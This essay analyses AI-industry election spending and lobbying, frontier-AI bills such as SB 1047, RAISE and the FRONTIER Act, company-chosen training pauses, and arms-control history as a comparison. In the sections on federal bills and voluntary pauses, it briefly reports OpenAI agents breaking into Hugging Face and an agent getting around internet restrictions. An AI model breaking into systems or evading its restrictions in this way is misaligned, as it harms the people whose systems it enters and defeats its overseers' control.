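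Spending totals for individual races differ for similar reasons. The Intercept puts spending on Bores at $21.3 million, while Stan's figures for the two sides add up to about $23 million. Bloomberg reports $4.1 million for Graham, but the total is $4.8 million in counts that include Building the Future, a separate committee linked to Leading the Future. The Daily Caller News Foundation mentions only the $2 million or more from Leading the Future's Republican arm.

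The $140 million often quoted for Leading the Future is the total of its announced commitments, which is far more than it spent. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network moved more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, an arrangement that a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules. Outsiders may therefore know how much the network spent without knowing exactly who controlled the money.

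According to Bloomberg's figures, the two AI networks together spent about 70% as much as Fairshake's $166 million. But Fairshake had one aim, while the AI networks opposed each other on regulation, and the one that wanted stricter rules spent more. The midterms resembled the fight over the Waxman-Markey climate bill in that both sides had wealthy supporters.

A broader count of donors would put AI ahead of cryptocurrency. Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, spent over $445 million on the election. He also has interests in cars, rockets and government contracts, so counting all of that as AI money would be misleading. Similarly, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in total, less than half of it to Leading the Future.

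### Why spending is a poor measure of influence

Leading the Future's 85% win rate is weak evidence of its power, because it put much of its general-election money into safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general-election races. A committee that backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance can expect about 43 wins out of 48, even if its money has no effect.

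Giving to a safe candidate can still buy access after the election. Primary spending can matter more than these figures suggest, because primary voters can't choose by party and may know little about the candidates. Leading the Future told TechCrunch that it concentrated on primaries for this reason. Neither effect would appear in a count of November wins.

Money can also influence politicians without anyone spending it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate legislators into avoiding AI regulation. If a legislator drops a bill because she remembers what happened to Bores, the committee spends nothing and its influence doesn't appear in the public record. Leading the Future reported $34 million in cash shortly before the election, enough to repeat its campaign against Bores four times. But the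 threat is weaker if legislators now think voters will punish them for taking the industry's side.

Companies can also spend heavily on lobbying because they are in a weak position. Japan's Nippon Steel spent $30,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $4.3 million in 2024, as the US government moved to block its purchase of U.S. Steel. The Washington Examiner's *Federal lobbying hit record $4.4 billion in 2024* reports that oil and gas companies also spent more that year to resist new environmental rules. AI companies' record spending in 2026 came while federal agencies were investigating them and public opinion was turning against data centres. A comparison of spending with results could therefore show that companies lobby most when they are losing, even if the lobbying helps them.

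### What research says political money buys

Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked in 2003 why there was so little money in American politics. They argued that if contributions reliably bought policy, the return would be so high that companies would give far more. Defence contractors and people connected with them, for example, gave about $11 million in the 2000 election, while the government was buying about $134 billion of defence goods a year.

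Ansolabehere and his co-authors reviewed about 40 studies of how contributions affected votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the results, the effect was either statistically insignificant or opposite to the one expected. They concluded that most contributions are a form of participation, much like giving to a charity, because most of the money comes from individuals, usually in small amounts.

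Super PACs have since made very large donations easier, so this description fits 2026 less well, but the original puzzle remains. The four largest builders planned over $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, while all reported federal lobbying in 2025 came to $5.08 billion. Either lobbying achieves less than people think, or these companies can get most of what they want with little of it.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors interviewed over 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 randomly chosen issues, then followed each issue for four years. The side with more money won about half the time, as you would expect if money made no difference.

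The study gave two main explanations. Lobbyists rarely work alone, so a wealthy company often has poorer groups on its side and wealthy opponents on the other. Existing policy also has a large advantage. Most of the issues saw no change, because reformers had to win at every stage of the process, while defenders could block them at any one. If existing policy already reflects earlier victories by the wealthy, the study understates how much money matters over the long run.

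This matters more for AI than the total amount spent. The United States has no federal law that limits frontier training, so opponents of a limit only need to keep things as they are. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A treaty would need 67 if all 100 senators voted. But this advantage comes from the American system of government, and companies would have had it even if they had built no data centres.

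The industry loses the advantage when it wants to pass a law itself. Leading the Future mainly wants a federal law that overrides state laws, and that would also need 60 votes in the Senate. Meanwhile, states can pass their own rules, which partly explains why Meta set aside $65 million for state elections.

### Compared with each older lobby

AI companies are richer than oil companies, and their supporters can raise election money faster, but oil companies have more experience in blocking state laws. Grist's *The fossil fuel industry is spending record amounts* (2026) reports that oil companies spent over $17 million on lobbying in California in the first half of 2026, nearly twice what OpenAI and Anthropic spent in Washington in nine months, and that several of the bills the oil companies targeted failed. Politicians are also wary of restricting oil supply because drivers notice petrol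 prices immediately, whereas few people would notice a cap on frontier training so quickly.

Finance is better organised than AI by nearly every measure. It spent about ten times as much on federal lobbying as the five large technology companies, and has branches and employees in every congressional district. AI's main advantage over finance may be the argument that the United States must beat China, since members of both parties see frontier models as a matter of national security. That argument seems to have persuaded few voters in 2026. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated where it needed to.

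Defence contractors need much less election money than the AI industry. They gave $7.7 million to campaigns in 2026, less than Leading the Future spent just to oppose Bores. Their factories and subcontractors employ people in many districts, and the government, their main customer, wants them to stay in business. A data centre that employs about 50 people gives a member of Congress much less reason to support the industry.

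AI companies could gain some of this protection by selling more to the military. Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* (2026) reports that dozens of military AI start-ups spent over $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, while traditional contractors' spending stayed flat. But the start-ups would have a strong reason to fight a cap on frontier training only if their next contracts depended on better models.

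## What AI companies and governments did when limits were proposed

Changes to a bill's text can reveal more about what an industry wants than lobbying totals, which show only that it is active. Since 2024, American states, Congress and the European Union have all considered rules for frontier AI. Most of these rules would require reports and audits without restricting the use of chips, so companies' responses to them only hint at how they would react to a cap on training.

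### State laws and what they lost

California's legislature passed the first major bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. They also would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

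Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047 in July 2024, and the bill's author, Scott Wiener, made many of them in August. He dropped a proposed state agency and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

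A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It has no audit or shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing dangerous models. Its main duties are to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it.

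| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developers may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers must publish and follow a safety framework |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

Technology trade groups had lobbied against the original bill, so they may have won these changes. But Hochul also had reason to copy California's approach because President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws days earlier, and a law that matched California's was harder to single out.

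Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, one of the duties that California had dropped. Connecticut enacted SB 5, a broad AI law, after the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked the governor to veto it.

In these cases, limits did not simply become harder to pass as companies built more. The first bill failed in 2024, when the four largest builders spent about $250 billion, but four states passed laws in 2025 and 2026, when spending was far higher. The laws that passed were weaker, however. California and New York both dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, a ban that could have cost developers far more than publishing a safety plan.

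### Attempts to bar state laws

The industry had less success when it needed Congress to pass legislation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican leaders then tried and failed to put the ban in that year's defence bill. Trump later signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

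CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends mostly on CCIA's assumptions about growth.

The next attempt combined a ban on state laws with federal safety rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July they introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published an outline that would override weaker state rules but let states keep stricter ones.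 Obernolte hadn't agreed to the change by December.

During a year of record data centre construction, the federal bill therefore moved away from what the industry wanted. AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July, and voters had elected Democratic majorities in November. Either event could have mattered more to legislators than the value of the data centres.

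### Europe's delay

In 2026 the EU postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were due to start that August and now start in December 2027. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

In 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the EU AI Act. Most of them were potential users of high-risk AI and owned few AI data centres. Officials also hadn't finished the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply. The EU's delay to the high-risk rules left the act's separate rules for general-purpose models in place, so it's weak evidence about limits on frontier AI.

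In late 2023, France opposed the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, in the hope that Mistral would grow. France itself had proposed that the Act cover these models 18 months earlier (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral".

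### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The differences between the draft and the FRONTIER Act show what Anthropic, a developer that supports regulation, wanted to change.

| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
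| When | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A foreseeable and imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring over 50 people |
| Sources of danger | Any that meet this test | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, or a model escaping its developer's control |
| Other federal agencies | | May not halt a model themselves |
| State laws | No new duties on disclosure, audits or incident reporting | Overrides state rules in the same three areas |

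The details come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government couldn't stop a model that threatened to cause $900 million in damage but not to seriously hurt anyone. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. One reason to think so is that the draft would ban other agencies from acting. Under current law, the government used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

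Anthropic may also have been motivated by distrust of the Trump administration, which had already banned it from Pentagon contracts in February, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write new rules. But he thinks a company might reasonably want to limit those powers if it didn't trust the executive to use them fairly. He also says the draft gives auditors better access to information. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Bullock in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, is more critical. He thinks Anthropic was more afraid of enforcement against itself than of weak enforcement against everyone.

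Anthropic responded to safety advocates' criticism of its draft bill within days. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that doesn't restrict state or federal regulation. thezvi reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

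This is some evidence that Anthropic tried to weaken the provision that could cost it the most. It may have wanted to protect its capital, since it would still owe rent on its computing while a court kept a model offline. But a company that owed no rent would also want to protect the income from its best model.

### Pauses that companies chose

AI companies have set stronger limits on themselves than any American law has. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. In September, it paused training of its most capable models again after one of its agents got around internet restrictions. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October.

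That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress across the industry in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted at the time that no company had named a model it would delay because of the proposal.

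On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if safety work went too slowly (UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*). The company also began waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, though Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait should slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

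Amodei called the delays costly. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX commits it to paying $1.25 billion a month for chips, so if it stopped using them all for six weeks, it would still owe about $1.7 billion in rent. Delaying the training of one model costs less, because the company can use the chips to serve customers or test existing models.

Investors didn't seem alarmed by the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors might have reacted differently to a longer or compulsory pause. Some of the rise may also have been a recovery from earlier losses, since Anthropic's market value had fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion.

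These pauses count against the idea that companies with large commitments can't slow down. But the slowdown didn't extend to construction. The four largest builders planned to spend more in 2026 than they had expected in January. A six-week model delay hardly affects a multi-year plan to buy chips, particularly when customers want more inference.

Voluntary pauses are also easy to reverse. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards proved inadequate. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A company worried about falling behind can more easily keep a promise to pause for six weeks than one with no end date.

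### Support for binding rules

A company may slow itself down yet oppose a law, or support a law while expecting most of the burden to fall on competitors. In September, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, the first time it had supported such a federal mandate (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). In a November essay, Amodei asked for more, including mandatory testing and risk assessments that cover models used only inside a company (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

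Critics suspect that the leading developers are asking for regulation to protect their own position. Vice President JD Vance said their requests seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich companies could afford the rules. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, which is far more than a start-up could afford.

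But the audits wouldn't necessarily apply to start-ups. Anthropic's policy framework covers only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Such rules could therefore hurt large companies that are behind, such as Meta, more than small ones. Even a rule that applied equally to all large developers could preserve Anthropic's lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts Amodei's warning about commercial races but doesn't think the company winning the race should set its pace.

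Support for waiting periods is better evidence that an AI company sincerely wants limits than support for audits. Anthropic already employs outside evaluators, so a law requiring them would add little to its costs. A compulsory 60-day wait would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than most competitors, because they depend most on having the newest model. Amodei has described waiting periods as promising, but Anthropic's draft bill didn't include one. Cimino said some of the ideas in Amodei's essay were too new to put into legislative language.

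The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits its signers to much less. Trump signed it in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the promises in court. Meta and Nvidia signed even though they oppose a coordinated slowdown, so the accord mainly shows what nearly every large company will accept.

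### Whether positions follow what companies own

The companies that own the most data centres weren't the most resistant in their responses to Amodei's September essay. They should have been if companies mainly wanted to protect existing data centres.

| Company | What a slowdown would put at risk | Response in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sales of new chips | Wanted no new laws and rejected a slowdown |
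| Meta | Its own data centres and models | Rejected a coordinated slowdown |
| Google | Its own data centres, models and Anthropic shares | The head of its AI laboratory supported pacing |
| Microsoft | Its own data centres and cloud sales | Said safety concerns should extend to developers in China |
| xAI | Its own data centres and models | Elon Musk supported pacing |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Models and contracts for rented computing | Supported pacing and outside evaluators |

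Under30CEO's *AI Regulation Fight Splits the Industry in Two Camps* describes the positions of Nvidia and Microsoft, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes those of Google and xAI.

The most useful comparison is between Google and Meta, which both own huge data centres and develop frontier models. Only Google's AI chief backed Amodei. A company's competitive position may explain this difference better than its data centres do, since a slowdown would make it harder for Meta to catch up. But xAI was also behind, and Musk supported the proposal. Praising an essay doesn't commit a company to anything, so these statements might not predict how the companies would respond to a bill.

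Nvidia, which depends on selling new chips, fits the theory better than the owners do. In August its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he was telling CBS that there was no risk of AI ending the world by 2030 (Dina 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He says companies should hold back products they don't trust, but he thinks market forces are enough to make them do it (Business Today, *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*).

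Under30CEO reports that AI chip shares fell worldwide after Amodei's September essay, though at least one analyst called the reaction overdone. Together with the rise in Anthropic's shares in November, this suggests that investors expect a slowdown to hurt chip makers more than developers. The comparison does not prove this, because the essay concerned the whole industry and Amodei's November announcement concerned only one company.

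Investors who own few data centres can be just as hostile to regulation. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups, and their firm opposed SB 1047 the same year. The firm's returns depend on the future value of young companies, which a strict rule could reduce even if it left every existing chip in use.

The most informative tests would be offers to exempt existing clusters or to compensate their owners. None of these proposals included either, so it is unknown whether either offer would reduce opposition. Companies have accepted audits far more readily than halts. A theory based on capital at risk would predict this, but any company that dislikes losing money would do the same.

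### Competition with China

Trump gave a simpler reason for refusing to slow down. Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Rivalry with China could explain his position regardless of how much American companies had invested in data centres. It also helps explain why he would sign a voluntary accord but resist binding rules that might apply only to the American side.

China's response gave Trump little reason to change his mind. The state-owned newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Neither the US nor China has publicly offered the other a verified limit that would bind both, so there's no evidence of what Trump would do if he could get one.

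The administration let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China after months of lobbying by Huang. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. A government concerned only with staying ahead of China would probably have refused these sales. This is the clearest case in this section of documented lobbying followed by the decision a company wanted, and it concerned future sales.

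None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments. In November leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Concern about China can therefore lead to limits as well as block them, though this proposal would restrict Chinese developers without limiting American training.

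Kraus gives several other reasons why democracies had turned away from AI safety by August 2025, including Trump's dislike of multilateral agreements and growing evidence that AI is useful and profitable. The Trump administration also lobbied against putting the EU's AI Act into effect. American companies stood to gain from that, but so did Trump, who regarded European technology rules as unfair to the United States.

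### Plans for the new Congress

From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Several of their proposals go well beyond audits. Representative Ted Lieu, who is joining the House Democratic leadership, wants to let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after certain serious incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

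Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that incident. The bill applies to systems offered to customers and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.

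Trade groups are still asking for one national standard. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, said in December that conflicting state rules could be especially expensive for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would let Congress handle catastrophic risks but opposes a three-year ban on state action. He called three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

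The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would come much closer to testing the lock-in claim. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public, so owners of training clusters would have to find other uses for them. Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House, where Democrats have 259, and 67 in the Senate, where they have 56.

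## Defence contractors, weapons laboratories and arms control

The Senate has several times approved arms-control treaties by the required two-thirds vote while American companies were building the weapons those treaties limited. Weapons factories are expensive, have few other uses and employ voters in many states, so if sunk capital reliably blocked limits, it should have blocked these treaties.

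### Battleships, and a lobbyist at Geneva

In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 15 unfinished battleships and battlecruisers on which the United States had already spent about $330 million. Five naval powers signed a treaty the following February, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 1. Under the treaty, the United States finished two of the 15 ships, turned two into aircraft carriers and scrapped the other 11.

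The government gave up the ships despite the money already spent on them. It owned them, so it bore most of the loss itself, and it avoided the cost of finishing and running them. Leicht adds that by then the Americans had little need for more naval power. The shipyards lost future orders, but the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, and the main navies soon began ordering more of them.

President Coolidge tried to close this gap at a second conference, in Geneva in 1927. Three American shipbuilders paid a publicist, William Shearer, to attend. Time's *Army & Navy* reports that he spent six weeks there spreading statistics to keep Britain and the United States from agreeing on cruisers. The conference failed. Two years later Shearer sued the companies for $257,655 in unpaid fees, and the Senate began an investigation.

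Shearer said the companies had paid him $25,000, according to Time's *National Affairs*, but a shipbuilding executive quoted in United Press Association's *Big Navies* testified that they had paid him about $46,750. The same executive said American shipbuilders had spent $143,000 trying to pass the Merchant Marine Act of 1928, which subsidised civilian shipping. They seem to have spent about three times as much trying to win civilian work as they spent on Shearer.

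It's hard to say how much Shearer achieved. *U.S. Naval Scandal* (Poverty Bay Herald, 1929) reports that Drew Pearson, a journalist who had been at Geneva, told the Senate that Shearer seemed to have real influence and was often with the naval experts. But in the Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist*, Shearer denies claiming that he broke up the conference. His own accounts aren't very reliable, because he had reason to exaggerate his influence when suing for his fee and to play it down in front of senators.

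The navy had its own objections. Shearer said that officers had supplied his data and that four admirals had urged him in 1924 to campaign against naval reductions, according to United Press Association's *U.S. Naval Scandal*. American admirals wanted large cruisers, while Britain wanted a greater number of smaller ones, and the talks would probably have failed over this even without Shearer. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers in 1930, so if the shipbuilders' money delayed a limit, the delay was about three years.

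### Production lines that needed new orders

President Eisenhower gave the best-known warning about the arms industry in his farewell address of January 1961. He said that a large, permanent arms industry was new to America and that the government had to guard against "unwarranted influence" from what he called the military-industrial complex. The text in *The Military-Industrial Complex* shows that he also thought the country needed the industry.

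Eisenhower's idea of a military-industrial complex is difficult to test because almost anyone who favours a weapon could belong to it. Time's *What Is the Military-Industrial Complex* describes a loose collection of interests without central direction, including legislators, unions, university scientists and even the shops near defence plants.

The political scientist James Kurth argued to Congress in 1977 that the United States bought some new weapons to keep existing factories busy (Joint Committee on Defense Production, *Defense Industrial Base*, 1977). He identified nine major aerospace production lines. When one of them finished a large contract, it usually began another within about a year, and the new weapon was normally an improved version of the old one. Kurth called this the follow-on imperative.

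| Production line | Old weapon | Production ended | New weapon | Production began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vought | F-8 fighter | 1966 | A-7 attack aircraft | 1966 |
| Boeing | Minuteman missile | 1968 | Minuteman III | 1968 |
| Lockheed, California | Polaris missile | 1968 | Poseidon missile | 1968 |
| Lockheed, Georgia | C-141 transport | 1968 | C-5A transport | 1968 |
| McDonnell | F-4 fighter | 1972 | F-15 fighter | 1973 |

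Kurth said the follow-on imperative could perhaps explain 15 of 17 major contracts between 1960 and 1977. One objection is that companies win follow-on contracts because experience makes them better at the work. Kurth replied that in at least three cases, including the C-5A, senior officials had overruled a technical board that preferred another company.

His count is still weaker evidence than it looks. By his own account, only three companies were likely to compete to build large bombers, so a random choice would pick the previous builder a third of the time. He also counted the B-1 bomber as a follow-on to the B-70, although the projects were six years apart. In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, Kurth (1984) found that the theory didn't easily explain the decision to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. He thought strategy and bureaucratic interests explained that decision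 better.

Some of his 1977 predictions matched later events. He expected enormous pressure to give Boeing a contract for either the MX missile or a cruise missile, and Boeing won the air-launched cruise missile contract in 1980. He also thought Vought's future was uncertain, and the company never got another major aircraft of its own.

The theory is about future orders, so it fits Nvidia, which needs continual sales, better than it fits the owners of existing data centres. It is also better at explaining which company gets a contract than at explaining whether a government will accept a limit.

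### The 1963 test ban

The main resistance to a nuclear test ban came from inside the government's weapons programme. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified documents to show that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Atomic Energy Commission and Edward Teller of the Livermore weapons laboratory pressed two presidents to keep testing. Private contractors played little visible part in the dispute.

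The scientists were divided. Teller argued that the Soviet Union could hide an underground explosion by muffling it, but Carson Mark of Los Alamos disagreed. A White House panel under the physicist Hans Bethe thought a ban would preserve an American lead.

The weapons establishment's secret expertise gave it influence that would not appear in lobbying budgets. In late 1958, air force analysts overestimated how many small Soviet earthquakes inspectors might confuse with nuclear tests, which made a test ban look harder to verify. The work was so highly classified that no one discovered the error for several years.

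By 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five or six inspections a year, but the Soviets had offered at most three. The two countries, with Britain, settled for banning tests everywhere except underground. The Joint Chiefs could still have doomed the treaty by testifying against it in the Senate. Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, lists the four "safeguards" they demanded for their support:

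- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly
- better monitoring of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity

Kennedy promised all four in a letter to Senate leaders. This won over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The laboratories kept their work, and underground testing became routine. In 1971 a Pentagon official said these tests had made the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles far more effective. But the government later dropped its promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests. President Ford relaxed the requirement in 1976, and Congress banned spending on it in 1993.

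### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

The army designed the Safeguard system to destroy incoming missiles with nuclear-armed interceptors. (The name is unrelated to the test-ban conditions.) In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on whether to stop it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie to save it. Three years later, the Senate voted 88–2 for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which let the United States and the Soviet Union have two defensive sites each. They later agreed to a limit of one each.

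The United States abandoned a partly built site in Montana and finished one in North Dakota. In October 1975, the House voted to shut the North Dakota site a day after it became fully operational. The system had cost roughly $6 billion.

Contractors such as McDonnell Douglas and Western Electric stood to lose much future work, but they had little control over the negotiations, which Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger ran largely in secret. The Joint Chiefs had more bargaining power. They supported the treaty on the understanding that the government would keep modernising its offensive weapons, including through the planned Trident submarine and B-1 bomber.

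Many prominent scientists argued that missile defence wouldn't work. Residents of several large cities also protested against plans to put interceptors near their homes, and Nixon moved the sites to remote missile fields. As with data centres, people living near a project could obstruct it for reasons that had little to do with the wider policy.

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after 30 years. President Bush's administration then asked for as much as $9 billion a year for missile defence, according to *A Statistical Analysis of Senate Support for Ballistic Missile Defense Systems*. Research had continued under the treaty, so an industry was ready to do the work. But the administration also had a strategic reason to withdraw, since it feared missiles from countries such as North Korea.

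### The B-1 bomber

President Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber in June 1977, after the government had spent billions of dollars on it. The manufacturer, Rockwell International, had campaigned hard to save it and, by the usual count, had over 5,000 suppliers in 48 states. Carter preferred to arm older bombers with cruise missiles, which was cheaper and gave work to Boeing. The House at first refused to cancel funding for two more B-1s but agreed in February 1978.

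In 1981 President Reagan ordered 100 B-1 bombers. Rockwell's suppliers can't by themselves explain his decision, because they were spread just as widely in 1977, when President Carter cancelled the bomber. The air force had wanted a new bomber all along, and relations with the Soviet Union had become much worse. Reagan had also campaigned on rebuilding the armed forces. The weapons laboratories had little to do with either decision.

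Congress helped make the revival possible by continuing to pay for test flights of the prototypes, which let Reagan restart the programme without waiting for a new design. Carter's decision was also easier to reverse than a treaty because no other country had given up anything in return.

### Missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is probably the clearest case of governments destroying valuable new equipment. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. The newest American models had entered service only in late 1983.

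American contractors barely resisted the treaty. The government had already paid for most of the missiles, and General Dynamics could still sell the navy a sea-launched version of its cruise missile. The laboratories could go on designing other warheads, and the treaty let both governments keep the nuclear parts of the warheads they removed.

The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty. Most of its American critics were conservative politicians and former officials. One was Bernard Rogers, NATO's recently retired commander, who feared that it would weaken the defence of Western Europe. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, gave up a short-range missile that his generals wanted to keep.

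### Whether local contracts predicted votes

According to *Congress and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 1991), Congress has gained much more influence over nuclear weapons policy since the 1960s. If local defence contracts shape how members use that influence, members with more contracts in their states or districts should support new weapons more often than colleagues with similar political views.

Researchers usually test whether defence contracts influence legislators' votes by comparing recorded votes with the value of contracts in each member's state or district. They also have to account for ideology. Suppose 80% of senators from states with large contracts vote for a bomber, compared with 50% of other senators. If the states with large contracts also elect more conservatives, the gap might shrink to a few percentage points among senators with similar views.

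In 1974 Robert Bernstein and William Anthony found that ideology explained Senate votes on missile defence between 1968 and 1970 much better than economic benefits did. In 1985 Richard Fleisher found that contracts had at most a modest effect on Senate votes about the B-1 bomber. Voters' opinions seem to have mattered more. In *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making* (1991), Larry Bartels estimated that public support for higher military spending added almost $17 billion, or about a tenth, to the 1982 defence budget.

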